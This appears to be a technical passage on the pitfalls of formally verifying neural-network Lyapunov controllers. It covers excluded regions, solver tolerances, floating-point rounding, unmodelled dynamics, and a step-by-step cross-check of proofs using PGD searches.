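A proof may leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and cover only the states where V is between c₁ and c₂. In that case, Theorem 3.1 of Li and colleagues still guarantees that every trajectory starting in the outer set V ≤ c₂ enters the inner set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there.

The proof starts from the first moment at which a trajectory could leave the outer set. The trajectory cannot leave through the edge of the box, because the theorem requires the motion there to point inwards, and it cannot cross the threshold c₂, because V is falling there. The same argument applies to the inner set. The band is closed and bounded, so V falls at no less than some minimum rate throughout it, and a trajectory cannot stay there forever.

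This last step requires the condition to hold also at V = c₁. The paper's explanation includes that level, but the printed formula covers only values above it. For example, if dx/dt = 0.1 − x, V = x² and c₁ = 0.01, then V falls wherever it exceeds c₁, but on a trajectory from x = 1 it approaches c₁ without reaching it.

The theorem does not require the target to be an equilibrium, so a controller whose output is slightly wrong at the target can still keep the machine nearby. However, it cannot make the machine settle at the target.

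Excluding a ball or a box around the target weakens the result, since V may rise inside it. In continuous time, when a trajectory leaves the ball, V is no higher than its maximum on the ball, so the guarantee applies to the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball. In discrete time, one step can carry the state well outside the ball. Wu and colleagues bound this jump for an excluded box that extends ε in each direction. They prove that trajectories end in the set V ≤ c₂ε, where c₂ is calculated from the Lipschitz constants of V, the controller and the dynamics. If those constants are 10, 5 and 2, and the controller's output at the target is exact, c₂ is 100. With ε = 0.1, the final set is V ≤ 10, and the result is useful only if the certified sublevel set extends beyond that level.

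Papers usually give the size of the excluded set as a percentage, which can be misleading. For the cartpole, Wu and colleagues exclude 0.01 per cent of the box they check, but that volume is about 8 per cent of the region of attraction they report. In Li and colleagues' example of a pendulum with a generous torque limit, the excluded set is 0.012 per cent of the region of attraction. That region is so large that the excluded area is still 0.36, equal to the area of a disc with a radius of 0.34. If the set is roughly a disc, the rod could keep swinging by about 19 degrees on either side of upright without contradicting the proof.

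None of the 50 million samples for the planar quadrotor landed in the excluded set. Li and colleagues list a final training box for this system with a volume of about 4 billion. If the samples came from that box, the excluded set could still have a volume of up to about 250, the same as a six-dimensional ball of radius 1.9. An engineer would learn more from the largest value of each coordinate in the excluded set, in metres or degrees, than from a percentage.

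### Solver tolerances and rounding

dReal's tolerance δ can cause false alarms but not false proofs. For dx/dt = −x and V = x², the rate of change of V is −2x². With δ = 0.001, dReal may report any state with −2x² ≥ −0.001, that is, any state within 0.022 of zero. The excluded set must cover those states, or training may never end even though V is valid. Chang and colleagues accordingly set δ much smaller than the parameter that defines their excluded ball.

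Some tolerances make the condition easier to pass rather than harder. According to Wu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues add a small tolerance that lets the condition fail slightly near the equilibrium. A reader therefore needs to know which kind of tolerance a proof uses.

A verifier can also miss states because of how it encodes the network. A mixed-integer solver needs upper and lower limits on the input to each ReLU unit. If the real value exceeds its limit at some state, the constraints have no solution there, and the solver never checks that state. Wu and colleagues point out that no fixed limit is safe, because scaling V up leaves the decrease condition essentially unchanged but makes the values inside the network larger. They calculate the limits by bound propagation instead.

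Rounding is harder to control because computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change a result. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A proof about exact real numbers may therefore not apply to the network that a computer runs.

Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to construct attacks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. For an ordinary trained network, they searched for inputs that violate robustness certified by a complete verifier, which is designed to settle every case. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. *Fooling a complete neural network verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) gives a similar warning.

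*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the network computes on the machine where it is deployed. The paper constructs networks that behave differently depending on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier tested. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for another type of certificate.

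Like the classifiers with planted counterexamples, most of these networks were built to cause failures, so they do not show how often rounding invalidates an ordinary proof. For a Lyapunov function with weights of moderate size, rounding is most likely to matter where V barely falls. Proving that V falls by a clear margin removes most of that risk. If engineers compress the controller after the proof, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits, the margin may not be enough. The compressed controller is a different function and needs its own proof.

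### What the model leaves out

Shi and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known exactly. In the planar quadrotor model of Li and colleagues, the mass is 0.486 kilograms, and at the target the controller produces just enough thrust to support that mass. If the real quadrotor is 10 per cent heavier, it accelerates downwards from the target at about 0.9 metres per second squared, so the target is not an equilibrium even though the proof for the model is correct.

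Continuous-time proofs also assume that the controller reacts instantly, whereas a computer updates its output at intervals. For dx/dt = u with u = −50x, V = x² decreases at every state except zero. If the computer updates u only every 0.05 seconds, each step turns x into −1.5x, and any nonzero state grows without limit. Wu and colleagues cite the computation time of learned controllers as a reason to work in discrete time. A discrete-time proof accounts for the update interval, but it depends on how accurately the model predicts the next state, and it does not check what happens between updates.

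Sensor models are also idealized. Yang and colleagues' quadrotor measures distances along six lidar rays with a range of five metres. Their proof allows for error in the initial state estimate but assumes that the measurements are exact.

A proof with a margin can tolerate some disturbance. Suppose that V falls at a rate of at least κV in the model, that the disturbance adds at most W to the velocity, and that ∇V is never longer than G. Then

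dV/dt ≤ −κV + GW,

so V still falls wherever it exceeds GW/κ. With κ = 0.1, G = 1 and W = 0.005, trajectories end up at or below V = 0.05, or at the inner edge of the proved band if that is higher. A stronger wind enlarges the final set, and the guarantee disappears once GW/κ reaches the outer threshold. This calculation needs a proved value of κ, which a clean search does not provide.

A PGD search that uses the same equations also has all of these modelling gaps. However, it makes other versions of the model easier to test, because it can vary the mass, friction and delay together with the state. Each extra parameter adds a component to the gradient, whereas a verifier may have to split its boxes along another dimension.

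### Repairable errors and an unproved claim

The case for formal verification is still stronger, because most of these errors can be located and fixed in known ways. A programmer can correct the excluded region, build u* into the controller, prove a margin or add a disturbance to the model. A search that finds no violations does not prove the Lyapunov condition, even if its code, region and model are all correct.

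The repair can be difficult, however. Correcting the region for the aircraft took one change to the code, but Wu and colleagues' method then had no result for that system. Shi and colleagues later trained a controller for it by a different method. A faulty proof also looks the same as a valid one, since both end with the message "verified".

Verifiers are also complicated programs. To handle continuous-time conditions, Li and colleagues derived new linear bounds for the derivatives of the tanh and sigmoid functions. The rules depend on whether the curve bends upwards, downwards or both ways over an interval, and a mistake in any of them could produce a false proof. PGD uses none of these bounds, so it can find a violation in a region that a faulty verifier has wrongly certified. Although PGD cannot prove anything, one confirmed violation is enough to refute the proof.

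### Searching for violations of a proved condition

Many verification programs already include a search, but it may have the same errors as the proof. α,β-CROWN normally runs PGD on the same region and formula that it later tries to prove, so a mistake in the region affects both the search and the proof. In Wu and colleagues' printed algorithm, PGD can start anywhere in the box, including at states the solver skipped. But the loop ends once the solver reports success, without a search of the final networks. That search would have taken little time compared with the 13 hours of training.

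A useful cross-check starts from the claim in the paper and shares as little code as possible with the verifier.

1. Write down the region, the excluded set, the thresholds, the dynamics, the time step and the required rate of decrease, using the paper and not its code.
2. Write a second program for the dynamics, the controller and V, taking only the trained weights from the original. Compare the outputs of both programs at random states.
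3. Evaluate the controller and the dynamics at the target, to confirm that it is an equilibrium.
4. Draw random states and compare which ones each program includes in the region. For the aircraft, this step alone would have exposed the error.
5. Run PGD on the final networks over the whole claimed region. Place extra starts near the excluded set, the thresholds and the edges of the box, and search separately for states from which the machine leaves the box.
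6. Recompute any violation in higher precision, and confirm that the state belongs to the claimed region.
7. Repeat the search with the controller software that will run on the machine, at the precision it will use.

If step 6 confirms a violation, the verifier can help locate the fault. The researchers can run it on a tiny box around the violating state. If it reports that the condition holds there, its bounds or its version of the formula must be wrong. If it finds the violation, the original run probably skipped that part of the region.

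The cross-check also needs testing. Researchers can deliberately damage a copy of V or the controller, for instance by reversing the sign of one output, and run both programs on it. If the damaged copy has an obvious violation and either program reports none, that program has a fault.

A cross-check that finds no violations does not prove that the verifier is correct. PGD can miss a narrow violation that the verifier also missed because of a faulty bound, and both programs may rely on the same wrong equations of motion. The cross-check is most effective against mistakes that affect many states, such as the one in the aircraft code, where the solver never checked a region that would have contained nearly half of all random starts.
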